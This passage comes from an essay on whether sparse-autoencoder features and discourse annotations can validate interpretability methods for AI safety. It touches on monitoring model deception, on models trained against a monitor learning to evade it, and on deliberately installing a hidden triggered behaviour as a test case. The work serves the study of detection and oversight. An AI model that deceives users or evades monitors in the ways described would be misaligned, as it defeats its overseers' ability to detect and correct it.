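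The results on self-assessment are more encouraging because they compare what the model wrote with something outside the text. When a reasoning model commented favourably on one of its own steps in a mathematics or science problem, the step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when the comment expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it was negative. Expressed doubt is therefore informative, but it isn't enough for a monitor to rely on alone, since nearly half of the steps that the models criticized were correct. The correlation also doesn't show that the comment reports what the model "believes", because the model may have learned which kinds of step tend to be criticized in its training text.

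The direct way to find out whether a step mattered is to change it. Suppose a model multiplies 3 by 17, gets 51, writes "Let me check", repeats the multiplication and answers 51. Cutting the trace off before the check would reveal little, because the answer probably won't change, and a check that finds no mistake shouldn't change it anyway. It's more informative to change the first result to 41 and let the model continue. If the model corrects the result in most samples after writing "Let me check", but seldom does so when the researcher removes that step and makes it answer at once, the check helps correct the error. Patching a candidate feature for checking, with the altered result in place, would test whether the feature contributes to the correction.

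### A case study with safety data

Features can also help people understand safety training data. Bhalla and colleagues applied their temporal SAE, whose high-level features stay steady across neighbouring tokens, to a public dataset from Anthropic. Each item has two replies to the same user, and a person has chosen the better one. The researchers searched the harmlessness subset for features whose average activity differed between chosen and rejected replies.

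Many of the features that were stronger in rejected replies had unsurprising descriptions, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". But the list also included "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases", though people are unlikely to find transition words harmful.

Bhalla and colleagues traced these features to a quirk of the dataset. In many items, one reply is harmful and goes along with the request at length, while the other is useless, often a single irrelevant sentence. People consistently preferred the useless one. Longer replies have more room for transitions. If harmful replies average six sentences and half of the sentences after the first open with a word like "however" or "then", a harmful reply has two or three such words on average and a one-sentence reply has none, although the words have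 nothing to do with harm. A model trained on these preferences could learn to be brief or evasive instead of harmless.

This is a useful discovery, and an ordinary SAE tried on the same data mostly produced irrelevant descriptions, such as one about bicycle parts. PDTB's human annotations could confirm that the feature described as "transition words and phrases" fires on connectives, which matters because a language model wrote the description. But even if the feature matched those connectives perfectly, the inference from transitions to harm would still be wrong. To catch that, someone had to read the replies and notice how they differed. Comparing only pairs of similar length would be a good further check.

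They also steered a model with 30 features and had another model grade the results, with some checking by hand. Their high-level features gave a better combination of the intended change and coherent text than features from other SAEs. This result supports using the high-level features for control, but the grades measured whether the text contained the feature's concept, not whether the model had become safer.

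### The claim that discourse structure matters for safety

Papers on how models process discourse often present the subject as important for safety. Miao and Kan open *Discursive Circuits* by calling discourse structure essential for safe and ethical behaviour. Bhattacharyya and Wein call it critical for aligning models with human preferences and promoting ethical behaviour. Neither paper tests its claim, since both measure only how a model completes a passage.

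The works they cite don't establish it either. Both papers cite *Align to Structure*, in which Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards for organizing text as human writers do. The models got better at writing essays and summarizing long documents. "Aligning" here means making the structure of the output resemble that of human writing, and well-organized disinformation can have that structure too.

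Both also cite *Talking Point based Ideological Discourse Analysis in News Events* (2025), in which Nakshatri, Mehta and colleagues had a language model extract talking points from 6,141 political news articles, including who does what to whom and how the article frames it. They used these to describe how the left and the right present the same event, then tested whether the descriptions helped to classify the politics of unseen articles. This could be valuable for studying bias in the media, and perhaps in model outputs. But "discourse" here means how political groups talk about an issue, and the relations extracted are between people and institutions rather than between clauses.

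Bhattacharyya and Wein's other citations are about controlling the style of generated text, generating long texts and identifying hate speech. Identifying hate speech has the clearest connection to safety, but finding it in human writing is different from making a model behave ethically.

Reasoning traces offer a more plausible route from structure to safety. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) starts from the problem that models which reason well often still produce harmful output, and connects it to how their reasoning is structured. That would make labels for planning and checking more relevant to safety than labels for concession or elaboration. The case for the older discourse relations is indirect, since they are a good place to test interpretability methods because people have already labelled them.

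### Would success on a harmless category carry over?

The argument for starting with concession is that researchers can check their results against thousands of human labels of known reliability, and nothing is at stake if the feature turns out to be a word detector. If a method can't find concession, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it to find deception, for which no comparable labels exist. Researchers can also practice catching word detectors, a problem that will recur with other features. A "concession" feature that fires on "but" makes the same kind of error as a "deception" feature that fires on words like "secretly", and the error is much easier to catch in the concession feature.

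Failure would be informative but not conclusive. Concession might be a useful category for linguists but not for language models. A model could lack a feature for it and still have one for deception, perhaps because deception changes what the model should write next in many situations. If an SAE missed concession because the sparsity penalty removed whatever varied from case to case, it would probably represent deception poorly too. But if no probe could find concession either, we would learn little about other concepts.

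Success on discourse annotations is harder to extend to alignment, partly because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a concession feature fires on 80% of concessions and 1% of everything else. If 3% of units are concessions, 71% of its firings are correct. If a model deceives its users in one reply out of 10,000, fewer than 1% of the firings of a deception feature with the same error rates are correct. A validation on PDTB can't show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough, because its 53,628 relations would contain only about five examples of anything that rare.

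A more basic difference is that writers want readers to notice a concession, so they use words like "however", which a feature can exploit. Someone who deceives wants the deception to go unnoticed. A feature's score on implicit relations is therefore a better guide to how a method might do on concealed behaviour than its score on explicit ones. It's still an optimistic guide, because a journalist who leaves out "because" isn't trying to hide the cause. A fixed corpus also doesn't react to being monitored, whereas a model trained against a monitor may learn to avoid whatever the monitor detects.

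The usual test also uses the concession labels to search the dictionary, and safety researchers often won't have labels for what they need to find. Bhalla and colleagues note that when a harm is already known and easy to measure, supervised methods such as probes may work just as well, and that SAEs are more useful for revealing problems nobody had thought to look for. Discourse annotations could test that ability too. One team would receive the features and some unlabelled text, without being told which relations to look for, and write down whatever distinctions it found. A second team would then compare those distinctions with the gold labels. Recovering concession this way would be much better evidence for a discovery method than finding it by searching with the labels.

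As an intermediate test between concession and real deception, researchers could deliberately train a hidden behaviour into a model. For example, they could train it to give way to mistaken users who say they are doctors and to hold firm with everyone else. They would know from the training which users should trigger the behaviour, and they could check when it occurred by running the model with and without the user's opinion. This would give them reliable labels for something that no reader could annotate from a single reply. A method that passed both this test and the one on implicit concession would deserve more trust than a method that passed only one. However, an installed behaviour may be simpler than one that develops by itself, and easier to find.
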